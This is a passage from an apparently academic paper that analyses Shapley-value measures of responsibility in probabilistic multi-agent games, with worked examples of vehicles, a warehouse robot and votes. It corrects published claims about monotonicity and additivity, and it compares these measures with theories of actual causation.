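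In the last row of the table, vehicle 2's brakes don't work at all, so it has no responsibility for the crash, and vehicle 1's degree is 0.8, double the 0.4 in the first row. This result is harder to accept than the others because a driver could avoid responsibility by letting the brakes wear out. The measure allows this because the game starts at the approach, when it is too late to repair the brakes. To count neglecting them as a contribution, we would have to start the game earlier and include maintaining them among vehicle 2's actions.

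### Starting from what happened

So far, we have started from the safest behaviour and let the agents go back to what they did. It may seem more natural to start from what they did and ask how much risk they could have removed. For a coalition $B$, suppose that its members switch to preventing the outcome while everyone else keeps to the profile. The risk they remove is

$$w(B)=v(N)-v(N\setminus B)$$

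If neither vehicle brakes, then $w$ is 0.8 for vehicle 1, 0.4 for vehicle 2 and 0.88 for both. The single-vehicle values are the reductions given at the start, and they add up to 1.2, more than the 0.88 for both. If vehicle 1 switches first, it removes 0.8 and vehicle 2 then removes the remaining 0.08. If vehicle 2 switches first, it removes 0.4 and vehicle 1 then removes 0.48. Averaging over the two orders again gives 0.64 for vehicle 1 and 0.24 for vehicle 2.

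This is true in general. When agent $i$ joins the agents in $B$ who have already switched, it removes

$$w(B\cup\{i\})-w(B)=v(J\cup\{i\})-v(J)$$

where $J$ contains everyone who has not yet switched, apart from $i$. The right-hand side is what $i$ contributes when it joins $J$ in the original version. The agents who came before $i$ now come after it, so each order has the same contributions as the reverse order in the original version. Averaging over all the orders includes every order and its reverse, so the Shapley shares are identical.

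We therefore don't have to decide whether an agent is responsible for adding risk or for failing to remove it. We can also compare Mu and Najib's degrees directly with those of researchers who start from what happened, such as Triantafyllou and colleagues, although they measure how far a team's reward falls short of the best it could have achieved. If a crash at the junction reduces the team's reward by one unit, their Shapley values for the vehicles are also 0.64 and 0.24.

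Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, start from a recorded accident. At each stage of the recording, they let a coalition choose the safest actions while the other agents repeat what they actually did. They assume that everyone acts as safely as possible from the next stage on, which isolates the effect of the actions at the current stage. They add up the resulting risks over all the stages and divide the total among the agents using the Shapley value. Unlike Mu and Najib, they need only a record of what the agents did, not their strategies.

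They rebuilt three accidents from the US road safety agency's records in a driving simulator and tested the method on them. In one, a car hit a pedestrian while another car drove alongside, and the car that hit the pedestrian received all the responsibility. In another, a car leaving a petrol station merged into the path of a lorry, and the car again received all the responsibility. The third accident was between a motorcycle and a car making a U-turn, and either could have avoided it by stopping in time. Each received 0.5, and a third vehicle nearby received 0. These results seem reasonable, but they don't test how the method handles chance, because every action in the simulation had its intended effect.

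Niu and colleagues also rescale the shares so that they always add up to 1. At the junction, this would change 0.64 and 0.24 to about 0.73 and 0.27, which are easy to compare but no longer show how much of the risk the vehicles could have avoided. If only vehicle 1 brakes, vehicle 2's degree rises from 0.08 to 1. This makes vehicle 2 look wholly responsible for the crash, even though the probability of a crash would still have been 0.12 if both vehicles had braked.

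### Three properties that do not hold

Mu and Najib also claim that the degrees have three properties. An agent's degree for a wider outcome is at least as high as its degree for a narrower one (monotonicity). Its degree for "one outcome or the other" is at most the sum of its degrees for the two outcomes (sub-additivity), and equals that sum if the outcomes can't both occur (exact additivity). For monotonicity and exact additivity, Mu and Najib require that the wider or combined outcome be avoidable, meaning that its probability is below 1 under at least one profile.

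None of the three claims holds, as a game with two agents and a single step shows. Each agent can act well or badly, and the next state records what both did. In the profile, both act badly. The coalition values and degrees for four outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Neither agent | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Both agents | Degree of agent 1 | Degree of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act badly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
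| Agent 2 acts badly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 acts badly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 acts badly and agent 2 acts well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome "agent 2 acts badly" is wider than "both agents act badly" because it includes every case in which both do. It is also avoidable, but agent 1's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for the narrower outcome and 0 for the wider one, so monotonicity fails. This failure is appropriate because agent 1 has no influence over how agent 2 acts.

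To test additivity, we can split the outcome "agent 1 acts badly" into two mutually exclusive parts, one in which agent 2 also acts badly and one in which agent 2 acts well. Agent 1's degree is 1/2 for the first part, 0 for the second and 1 for the whole outcome. Since 1 is more than 1/2 + 0, sub-additivity and exact additivity both fail.

The proof of sub-additivity wrongly assumes that the minimum of a sum is at most the sum of the minima. It is actually at least that large. Suppose agent 1 keeps to its strategy of acting badly and agent 2 is free. Agent 2 can rule out the first part of the outcome by acting well or the second by acting badly, so the minimum for each part is 0. It can't do both, so the minimum for the whole outcome is 1.

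All three proofs also assume that raising coalition values never lowers an agent's degree. The Shapley value can violate this because it depends on the differences between coalition values. Moving from "both act badly" to "agent 2 acts badly" raises the value of the coalition containing only agent 2 from 0 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Agent 1 used to add 1 by joining agent 2 and now adds nothing, so its degree falls to 0. The proofs of exact additivity and monotonicity also assume that every agent has a positive degree for any avoidable outcome, and agent 1's degree of 0 contradicts this.

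The claims conflict with the three fairness properties, so correcting the proofs would not make the claims true. Any rule that gives equal shares to symmetric agents, gives nothing to null players and divides the whole attributable value must produce the degrees in the table.

Monotonicity can fail even with one agent. If the health adviser prescribes treatment A, its degree for the patient's death is the whole attributable value, 0.45. For the narrower outcome "the patient dies after treatment A", the degree is 0.55, because the adviser could have ruled out that outcome by prescribing something else. We have to be careful when comparing degrees for differently described outcomes, because the description also affects how much of the risk was avoidable.

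Mu and Najib's illustration of sub-additivity also contains a wrong value. They give "crash or safe passage" a value of 0.12 for every coalition when both vehicles brake. The correct value is 1, because one of these outcomes always happens at the next step. The error doesn't change the degrees of responsibility, which are 0 because all the coalitions still have the same value.

Weaker versions of the claims hold. Widening an outcome can't lower an agent's degree if none of the agent's contributions gets smaller. The degrees for two outcomes that can't both occur add exactly if, whichever agents are free, one way of acting minimises both probabilities. Suppose that 30% of crashes at the junction are serious, whatever the vehicles do. Braking minimises the probability of both serious and minor crashes, so vehicle 1's degree of 0.64 splits into 0.192 for a serious crash and 0.448 for a minor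 one. For any two outcomes that can't both occur, the attributable value of the combined outcome is never more than the sum of their separate attributable values, because their probabilities under the profile add exactly, while the lowest probability of the combined outcome is at least the sum of their lowest probabilities.

### Giving up efficiency

Efficiency is the property that other rules most often lack. The Banzhaf index uses the same contributions as the Shapley value but gives every coalition the same weight, $1/2^{\,n-1}$. An agent's index is therefore the average difference it makes if each of the others is equally likely to have joined or not. With two agents, the index equals the Shapley value, so the shares at the junction stay the same. With three or more, the agents' indices can add up to more or less than the amount being divided.

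Each of the three men pushing the car makes a difference to two of the four coalitions he could join, so his Banzhaf index is 1/2. The men's indices add up to 1.5 for an outcome whose attributable value is only 1. If it had taken all three to push the car, each man's index would have been 1/4, for a total of 0.75.

In the simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, the Banzhaf index assigned more than the whole shortfall when the threshold was 7. Calculating from the agents' weights gives indices of 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, from the heaviest agent to the lightest, which add up to 1.25 times the shortfall. The corresponding Shapley shares are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

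We could still use the Banzhaf index to measure how much difference an agent typically makes, or to rank the agents. But if each agent had to pay a share of the damage equal to its index, the three men would pay for one and a half cars. Rescaling the indices to the right total would restore efficiency but break contribution monotonicity, so an agent's share could change because of other agents' contributions, even if its own stayed the same. This follows from Young's theorem, because the rescaled indices would still be symmetric, and only the Shapley value is efficient, symmetric and contribution monotonic.

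We might also give up efficiency to satisfy what Triantafyllou and colleagues call rationality, which requires that no group be blamed for more than it could have removed by itself. Each lorry driver who gets half the responsibility for the blocked lane might appeal to this, because moving just one lorry would have changed nothing. Rationality then assigns nothing to either driver, so no one is responsible for any of the avoidable blockage.

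A more serious objection to the Shapley value concerns incentives. Triantafyllou and colleagues define performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent never get more blame for switching to a strategy that does at least as well, given what the others do. They prove that no rule can have this property together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. In the lorry example, if lorry 2 blocks the lane, parking lorry 1 across it too doesn't change the outcome, so performance monotonicity requires that driver 1 get the same degree of responsibility either way. But the other three properties require a degree of 1/2 if driver 1 parks there and 0 if driver 1 stays away. The Shapley value seems to give the better answer in this case, because it distinguishes a driver who blocks the lane from one who stays away.

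The measure does worse when an agent can reduce the risk. Suppose vehicle 2 picks a side at random on the narrow road, so the vehicles collide with probability 0.5 if vehicle 1 pulls over to its left. If vehicle 1 can also stop where it is, doing so lowers the probability to 0.4 whatever vehicle 2 does. Stopping is safer, but it raises vehicle 1's degree of responsibility from 0.05 to 0.2. The degree for pulling over is lower because it is calculated on the assumption that vehicle 2 could have matched vehicle 1 and avoided the collision. Once vehicle 1 has stopped, vehicle 2 can't reduce the risk.

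Triantafyllou and colleagues observed a similar problem in a simulation where one agent moves an actor around a grid and a second agent can overrule the first, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans using a model of the first, and its decisions are best when that model is accurate. But the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not assign it the least blame when the model was accurate, so an agent trying to minimise its blame would have had a reason to make worse decisions.

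Their alternative, average participation, starts with the risk that each non-empty coalition could have removed. It divides that risk equally among the coalition's members who make a difference to at least one coalition, then averages the results over all non-empty coalitions. On the narrow road, vehicle 1's degree falls from about 0.12 to 0.07 when it stops, as we would want. The rule guarantees that the degree won't rise, but only if the change of strategy doesn't affect which agents can make a difference. It also assigns less than the full attributable value. At the junction, with neither vehicle braking, it gives vehicle 1 about 0.41 and vehicle 2 exactly 0.28, leaving about 0.19 of the avoidable 0.88 unassigned. Anyone dividing the cost of a crash would need another rule for the rest.

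## How the length of the history changes the result

The horizon $k$ makes no difference at the icy junction, where the risk is settled in a single step. Most risks take more steps, and for these the degree of responsibility depends on $k$. For example, a driver passes many junctions, and worn brakes may take months to fail.

A horizon keeps the calculation finite, because a game with finitely many states and actions has finitely many histories of $k$ steps. When there is a horizon, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute probabilities exactly by working back from the last step. For outcomes with no time limit, they can only approximate the probabilities by repeating a calculation many times.

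He and Parker treat reaching a state within $k$ steps and reaching it at any time as separate objectives, and the two can lead to very different degrees of responsibility. On the loop road, where vehicles that get through safely return to the same junction, each lap carries a crash risk of at least 0.12, so the vehicles are certain to crash eventually even if both always brake. Without a time limit, every coalition therefore has the value 1 and both vehicles have a degree of 0. This matches the definitions of Parker and colleagues, under which nobody is responsible for an inevitable outcome. With a limit of one lap, two vehicles that never brake have degrees of 0.64 and 0.24, so a degree reported without its $k$ is incomplete.

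### A risk that returns at every step

Suppose a warehouse robot carries glass across a hall. On each trip, it drops its load with probability 0.05 if it hurries and 0.01 if it takes care. The robot always hurries, and the outcome is that it drops a load within $k$ trips. There is only one agent, so its degree of responsibility is the whole attributable value:

$$D(k)=(1-0.95^k)-(1-0.99^k)=0.99^k-0.95^k$$

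| Trips | Probability of a drop when hurrying | Probability of a drop when careful | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.096 | 0.306 |
| 40 | 0.871 | 0.331 | 0.540 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.634 | 0.360 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The robot behaves the same way in every row, yet its degree rises from 0.04 to 0.54 and then falls almost to 0. The degree is low over a few trips because the robot would probably not drop anything even if it hurried, and low over hundreds of trips because even a careful robot would almost certainly drop something.

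The degree is highest at $k=40$. One more trip raises the hurrying robot's probability of a drop by 0.05 times the chance that it has dropped nothing so far. For a careful robot, the increase is 0.01 times the chance that it has dropped nothing. The degree therefore rises until the careful robot is five times as likely as the hurrying one to have dropped nothing. That ratio is just under five after 39 trips and above five after 40, so the 40th trip is the last one that raises the degree.

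The low degree at 500 trips hides a large effect on timing. On average, the hurrying robot first drops a load on its 20th trip and the careful robot on its 100th, so hurrying brings the first drop forward by 80 trips. This figure is also the sum of the degrees over all horizons:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(0.99^k-0.95^k\right)=100-20=80$$

The two agree because the average waiting time for an event is the sum, over all $k$, of the probability that it has not happened within $k$ steps. So in this example, the area under the curve of degrees measures how much sooner the harm came.

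A long horizon also magnifies errors in the model. Suppose we know only that the careful robot's risk is between 0.005 and 0.015 per trip, as in the interval models of He and Parker. The degree is then between 0.035 and 0.045 for one trip, but between 0.21 and 0.60 for 100 trips. He and Parker distinguish models in which the unknown probability stays fixed from models in which it may change at every step, but this range is the same for both because the extremes occur when the risk stays at one end of the interval.

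With several agents, the horizon affects their shares as well as the total. Suppose neither vehicle ever brakes on the loop road. They crash on the first lap, so $v$ is 1 for the coalition of both vehicles at every horizon. If vehicle 1 is free, it brakes on every lap and they avoid a crash for $k$ laps with probability $0.8^k$. If only vehicle 2 is free, the probability is $0.4^k$, and if both are free it is $0.88^k$. The Shapley formula then gives

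$$D_1=\tfrac12\left(0.88^k+0.8^k-0.4^k\right),\qquad D_2=\tfrac12\left(0.88^k-0.8^k+0.4^k\right)$$

| Laps | Degree of vehicle 1 | Degree of vehicle 2 | Total | Vehicle 1's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.240 | 0.880 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.147 | 0.774 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.105 | 0.528 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.193 | 0.086 | 0.279 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 57% |

Vehicle 1's share rises at first because vehicle 2's poor brakes are even less effective over two laps than over one. Over 20 laps, neither vehicle has much chance of preventing a crash alone, and almost all of the remaining chance depends on both braking. This is close to the case of the two lorry drivers who could clear the lane only together, so the vehicles' shares approach one half.

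The crash is the same physical event in every row, because it always happens on the first lap. Describing it as "a crash within ten laps" instead of "a crash on the first lap" cuts vehicle 1's degree from 0.64 to 0.19.

### Harm that arrives after the horizon

A horizon can also end before an action has had its effect. Suppose a driver is on an icy mountain road. At each step, she can stay on the road, where she crashes with probability 0.1, or turn onto a side track that ends at a cliff. If she turns off, she is safe at that step but certain to crash at the next.

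She stays on the road at the first step and, if she hasn't crashed, turns off at the second. With a horizon of two steps, the probability of a crash is 0.1, because the track has not yet taken her to the cliff. No strategy gives a lower probability, since staying on the road for both steps gives 0.19 and turning off at once gives 1. Her degree of responsibility is therefore 0.

With a horizon of three steps, her strategy leads to a crash with probability 1. She could have reduced that probability to 0.19 by staying on the road for two steps and turning off at the third, so her degree is now 0.81.

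| Horizon | Probability of a crash under her strategy | Lowest probability | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.729 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.613 | 0.387 |

The strangest result comes from a horizon of one step. It counts her sensible decision to stay on the road against her, with a degree of 0.1, because turning towards the cliff would have been safe for one step. A horizon of two steps misses her fatal decision.

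From three steps onwards, the degree is $0.9^{k-1}$, which falls for the same reason as the robot's degree. She can't stay on the icy road forever without crashing, so she can avoid less of the risk over a longer horizon.

The lowest probabilities in the table also depend on delaying the crash past the horizon. At every horizon, the best strategy is to turn off at the last step, so that the crash comes just too late to count. This delay doesn't benefit the driver, but with a horizon of two it makes her actual strategy look faultless.

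We can solve this problem by changing the outcome to "the driver has crashed or is on the track". Under her strategy, this outcome has probability 1 within two steps. The lowest she can make it is 0.19, by staying on the road, so her degree is 0.81 at $k=2$. If the track led to a crash with a probability of only 0.7, we could count reaching it as 0.7 of a crash. Her strategy would then score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, and her degree would be 0.54.

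### Strategies that depend on the time left

The driver is in the same state at both steps but acts differently, so her strategy is step-dependent. Mu and Najib's restriction to memoryless strategies rules it out, and the restriction applies to the free agents as well. A memoryless driver who stays on the road with probability $p$ at the first step must do so with the same probability at the second. With a horizon of two steps, she crashes with probability

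$$p\,(0.1+0.9\times 0.1\,p)+(1-p)=1-0.9\,p+0.09\,p^2$$

This probability falls as $p$ rises, so she does best by always staying on the road, which gives 0.19. With a step-dependent strategy, she can reduce it to 0.10.

A driver who always stays on the road has a 0.19 probability of crashing within two steps. Her degree of responsibility is 0 if we compare her only with memoryless alternatives, but 0.09 if we also allow step-dependent ones.

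Mu and Najib's definition gives 0, but their algorithm gives 0.09. The algorithm computes a coalition value by fixing the coalition's strategies and treating the remaining choices as a Markov decision process, a model in which one decision-maker faces only chance. It then uses standard methods to find the lowest probability of an outcome. When the outcome has a time limit, those methods allow choices to depend on the number of steps remaining.

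Mu and Najib also say that memoryless strategies are enough for reaching or avoiding a state. In a Markov decision process, this is true without a time limit but can fail with one, as the driver example shows. *Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (2019) reports that PRISM-games, a program for analysing such games, produces memoryless strategies for outcomes without a time limit and finite-memory strategies for outcomes with one.

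Restricting only the free agents to memoryless strategies would be worse, because an agent's contribution could then be negative. If the driver stays on the road and then turns off, her crash probability over two steps is 0.10. The lowest probability for a memoryless driver is 0.19, so her attributable value would be −0.09. The proof that no agent makes a negative contribution assumes that a free agent could still follow its original strategy, so the alternatives must include every strategy that the profile uses.

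A simple fix is to add a step counter to the state. We replace each state $s$ with copies $(s,j)$, where $j$ is the number of steps remaining. An action that led from $s$ to $s'$ now leads from $(s,j)$ to $(s',j-1)$ with the same probability, and the game stops when $j$ reaches 0. A strategy that depends only on the new state can therefore depend on the number of steps left. The driver can stay on the road in (road, 2) and turn off in (road, 1), which gives the lower probability of 0.10.

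The new game has at most $k+1$ times as many states. Agents can still follow their old memoryless strategies by ignoring the counter, so the probability under an existing profile doesn't change. The lowest probability may fall, so the attributable value stays the same or rises. The definition and the algorithm now agree, and the free agents gain nothing from remembering more, by He and Parker's theorem on games with a fixed number of steps.

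Agents might gain from remembering more of the history if they could not see the whole state. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies such agents using a logic for what groups of agents can achieve and with what probability. If the agents have unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide every question the logic can express, so the paper limits each agent's memory to a fixed size. A horizon of $k$ steps also makes the problem finite, because it limits how many observations an agent can make, but the number of possible observation sequences may grow exponentially with $k$.

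Step-dependence helped the driver only by letting her postpone the crash. If we count being on the track as part of the outcome, the lowest probability over two steps is 0.19 whether or not her strategy depends on the step. But a deadline can also be a real part of the agent's situation, as when a courier has two hours to cross a mountain pass. If she waits for an hour, she gets across with probability 0.5 and is otherwise still waiting. If she takes an old track, she gets across within the hour with probability 0.6, but otherwise her van breaks down for good. Waiting for both hours fails with probability 0.25. Waiting for one hour and then taking the track fails with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and no memoryless strategy can match this.

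The courier who keeps waiting has missed a better option, so her degree of responsibility of 0.05 for failing to arrive is reasonable. We should therefore allow step-dependent strategies and define the outcome so that postponing a harm does not count as preventing it.

### Counting, probability and entropy

Mu and Oren take another approach to responsibility over time. They measure the size of sets of histories and define an agent's degree as a ratio of two sizes. Their full paper offers three measures of a set $L$:

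$$C(L)=|L|,\qquad P(L)=\sum_{\rho\in L}P(\rho),\qquad H(L)=\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{\log_2(1+|L_n|)}{n}$$

The counting measure $C$ is the number of histories in the set, and the probabilistic measure $P$ is their total probability. The entropy $H$ measures how quickly the number of histories in $L_n$, those of length $n$, grows with $n$. If each step leaves two possibilities open, $L_n$ contains $2^n$ histories and the entropy is 1 bit per step.

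The degree of active responsibility is the number of histories in which the agent follows its plan and the outcome occurs, divided by the number of all histories in which the outcome occurs. For passive responsibility, Mu and Oren count the histories in which the agent avoids the outcome while the others keep to their plans, and divide by the number of all histories that avoid it. For contributive responsibility, they compute the active ratio for each coalition that contains the agent and could be part of the outcome, then average the results. A correction factor sets a ratio to 0 if the outcome could not have been avoided or, for passive responsibility, if the plan would not have produced it.

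They introduce entropy because of a difficulty with long horizons. Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate they get a reward, if both defect they pay a fine, and if only one cooperates, that agent loses out. Suppose each cooperates half the time. Making the same choice as each other in every round is difficult. Making different choices at least once in every 100 rounds is easy. Mu and Oren give the probabilities of doing so for $t$ rounds as

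$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^t\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2^{100}}\right)^t$$

Both approach 0 as $t$ grows, so in the limit only the entropy distinguishes the easy task from the difficult one. Four joint actions are possible in each round, so the whole game has an entropy of 2. Always having to match leaves two of them, which gives an entropy of 1, while having to differ once in every 100 rounds gives about 1.99.

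This is a good argument against using probabilities in the limit, but a horizon already removes the difficulty. After ten rounds, the agents have always matched with probability 1/1024, while the easier outcome has had no chance to fail. The second expression takes nearly $10^{30}$ rounds to fall to one half. When all joint actions are equally likely, the entropy also contains no information beyond the probabilities. A history of $n$ rounds then has probability $4^{-n}$, so

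$$H(L)=2+\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{\log_2 P(L_n)}{n}$$

The entropy is therefore 2 minus the rate at which the probability shrinks, which we could read off a curve of the probabilities over $k$. The entropy only counts histories, so it does not reflect whether some joint actions are more likely than others.

In their short 2026 account, Mu and Oren plot the measures for up to 20 rounds in a game where each agent cooperates with probability 0.75. The full paper uses 0.75 in its example of active responsibility and 0.5 in the other two examples. It gives the following degrees of responsibility for agent 1.

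| Kind of responsibility | Outcome within $t$ rounds | Counting | Probabilistic | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Agent 2 cooperates at least once | 1/2 | 1/4 | Rises towards 1 |
| Passive | Both cooperate in the same round at least once | 1/3 | 1/3 | Rises towards 1 |
| Contributive | The agents match in every round | $1/2^t$ | $1/2^t$ | $1/(2t)$ |

Mu and Oren conclude that the entropy measure best matches our intuitions about time. The degree of responsibility rises when an outcome becomes easier to reach, as in the examples of active and passive responsibility. It falls when the outcome becomes harder to reach, as in the example of contributive responsibility, but more slowly than the probability does.

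The example of active responsibility does not support this conclusion. Mu and Oren describe the outcome as reaching a state in which either both agents cooperate or only agent 2 does, which means that agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 has no influence over that. Its plan requires it to defect in the final round, and its probabilistic degree of 1/4 is just the probability that it does so. If it defected nine times out of ten, its degree would be 0.9. Under Mu and Oren's yes-or-no definition, agent 1 isn't actively responsible, because agent 2 could defect in every round whatever agent 1 did.

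The entropy degree for this outcome also rises for a reason unrelated to agent 1's influence. Mu and Oren give it as

$$\frac{\log(1+3^{t-1})}{\log(1+2\times3^{t-1})}$$

The 3 should be a 2, because only two joint actions are possible in each of the earlier rounds in which agent 2 defects. With either number, one set of histories is twice as large as the other. Taking logarithms turns this factor of two into a fixed difference, which matters less as $t$ grows. The corrected degree is 0.63 for one round, 0.81 for five and 0.95 for 20. The coalition values give agent 1 a degree of 0 at every horizon and agent 2 a degree of $1-0.25^t$, as we would want.

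For the outcome that both agents cooperate at least once, the degree rises with the number of rounds under both approaches. If each agent cooperates with probability 0.75 in each round, the coalition values give each a degree of $\tfrac12(1-(7/16)^t)$, which is 0.28 for one round and 0.49 for five. The degree does not later fall as the robot's does, because either agent can prevent the outcome for any number of rounds by always defecting. With the same probabilities, Mu and Oren's probabilistic measure would give 3/7 at every horizon, so it does not capture this rise.

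The contributive example has a smaller arithmetical problem. Agent 1's plan is compatible with only one of the $2^t$ histories in which the agents match throughout. Applying the entropy formula at length $t$ gives $1/\log_2(1+2^t)$, or about $1/t$, which is twice the published value. Taking the limit in the definition literally would give a degree of 0, because the number of compatible histories stays at one as $t$ grows.

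A larger problem is that the ratio compares the agents' plan with every other way of matching. The number of alternatives grows with $t$, so the degree falls even if the agents follow their matching plans exactly. But at any horizon, either agent could have broken the match by changing one choice. The coalition value is 1 when both keep to their plans and 0 otherwise, so the degree based on it stays at 1/2 for each agent. The decline in Mu and Oren's measures reflects how specific the plan is, not how much difference the agent made.

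The 2026 account also gives a different formula for the entropy degree than the full paper does. The 2026 formula divides the logarithm of a proportion by the length of the longest history. A proportion is at most 1, so the result can never be positive, but the plotted degrees are positive. The definitions in the full paper are the ones to use.

### Choosing the horizon

The purpose of the assessment often suggests a horizon. If an engineer inspects the warehouse robot after every 40 trips and can correct its behaviour, 40 trips is a natural choice. If the question is who should pay for damage during a one-year contract, the horizon should cover the year. In both cases the horizon comes from outside the model and is not chosen to produce a particular degree of responsibility.

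The horizon also has to leave enough time for the harm to appear. The driver's decision at the second step causes a crash at the third, so a horizon of two is too short to assess it. We can check for this problem by looking at what the free agents do in the last few steps. If they lower the probability of the outcome only by postponing it, we should lengthen the horizon or count the dangerous states as part of the outcome. Lengthening the horizon may not be enough, because the free agents can postpone the harm past the new horizon too. In the driver's case, counting the track as part of the outcome works at every horizon.

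We must also state how long a step is. If we counted each batch of ten trips as one step, the robot's horizon of 40 would become a horizon of 4. "Within 4 steps" could then mean 4 trips, which give the robot a degree of 0.15, or 40 trips, which give it a degree of 0.54. Because the degree depends on the number of trips, we can't compare one robot's degree over 10 trips with another's over 100, even if the two robots do the same work.

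Even with these precautions, several horizons may be reasonable, and people with an interest in the result can choose the one that suits them. The robot's maker could report a degree of 0.04 for a single trip or 0.007 for 500 trips, while the owner of the broken glass could report 0.54 for 40 trips. All three figures are correct. Fixing the horizon before the assessment prevents this, but a result for one horizon still doesn't show how much it depends on that choice.

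It is therefore better to report the degrees as a curve over $k$ than as a single number, and to mark the horizon that matters for the decision. A sudden jump, like the driver's from 0 to 0.81, suggests a delayed effect. A slow decline towards 0 means that the agents could only have postponed the harm. If the curve levels off above 0, as it does at the original junction, they could have reduced the risk permanently. The curve can also show when a tight deadline distinguishes two rival causes because one of them would have acted too late.

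With several agents, the report should include a curve for each, since their shares of responsibility may change with the length of the history even when their behaviour does not. On the loop road, vehicle 1 has 73% of the responsibility for a crash within one lap and 57% for a crash within 20. If the length of the journey is uncertain, we can average the degrees of responsibility, weighted by the probability of each length. For a journey equally likely to last one lap or 20, the average is about 0.34 for vehicle 1 and 0.14 for vehicle 2. Averaging is simple here because braking is safest however long the journey lasts. For the driver on the mountain road, the best action depends on how many steps remain, so averaging her degrees would assume that she knew when the journey would end.

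## Comparison with theories of actual causation

We use theories of actual causation to decide whether one particular event caused another, such as whether a driver's failure to brake caused a crash. A degree of responsibility should fit the answer unless there is a good reason for it not to. Philosophers and lawyers have collected many cases in which simple definitions of causation give the wrong answer, and we can use these cases to test Mu and Najib's Shapley measure.

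The simplest definition is the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the test to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used one in tort law. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, cites experimental evidence that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise. If neither vehicle brakes on a dry road, both failures to brake pass the test.

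The test fails when either of two events would be enough by itself to produce the outcome. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test and the fire seems to have no cause. The same problem arises with the two lorries blocking the lane.

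The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, counts both the match and the lightning as causes of the fire. Each is sufficient for the fire on its own, so each is a necessary element of the sufficient set that contains only itself.

Halpern and Pearl's structural definition also counts both the lightning and the match as causes of the fire. Let $L$, $M$ and $F$ be 1 if the lightning, the match and the fire occur, respectively, and 0 otherwise. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation is $F=\max(L,M)$. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is $F=\min(L,M)$. The definition lets us change other variables before we ask whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause. To test the lightning when either is enough, we set $M$ to 0. The fire now depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause.

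Without limits on these changes, too many events would count as causes, so the outcome must still occur after the changes if the suspected cause does. It must also still occur if we return any variables on the path from the cause to the outcome to their actual values. The second condition makes no difference in the forest fire example, but it matters when one cause produces the outcome before another can. Finally, a cause can't include anything unnecessary, so "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire.

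*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* replaces these limits with a simpler and stricter one.

We may hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. The lightning alone is not a cause, because the match still starts the fire without it. The lightning and the match together are a cause, because removing both prevents the fire and removing only one does not. As the 2015 paper notes, what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this version.

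Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives a definition of causation based on the NESS test and conditions under which it is equivalent to the structural definition. All the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered meet those conditions.

### Being decisive and sharing a total

These definitions say only whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for anything that is not a cause and otherwise

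$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

where $m$ is the least number of other changes needed to make the agent decisive. An agent is decisive if the outcome would have been different had that agent alone acted differently.

Their main example is a vote among 11 people. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter is decisive, so $m=0$ and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to change sides before a given supporter became decisive, so $m=5$ and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

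The Shapley measure depends on the value of each coalition. A coalition with at least six supporters guarantees the victory, so its value is 1. Any other coalition has value 0, because everyone outside it can vote against the candidate. Adding an opponent never changes a coalition's value, and the supporters are interchangeable, so the supporters share the total of 1 equally.

| Result | Chockler and Halpern, each supporter | Sum | Shapley measure, each supporter | Sum |
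|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 | 1 |
| 9–2 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/7 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern's degree measures how close a supporter was to being decisive, while the Shapley measure divides a fixed total, so the same number can describe opposite situations. After a vote of 1001–0, Chockler and Halpern give each supporter 1/501, because 500 others would have to change sides before that supporter's vote became decisive. The Shapley measure gives each supporter 1/501 after a vote of 501–500, when each was already decisive.

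The forest fire example shows the same difference. To apply the Shapley measure, we replace the lightning with a second arsonist, so that both causes are acts of agents.

| Test or measure | Either match is enough | The fire takes both matches |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Both are causes |
| NESS test | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Original structural definition | Both are causes | Both are causes |
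| Modified structural definition | The two together are a cause | Both are causes |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley measure | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

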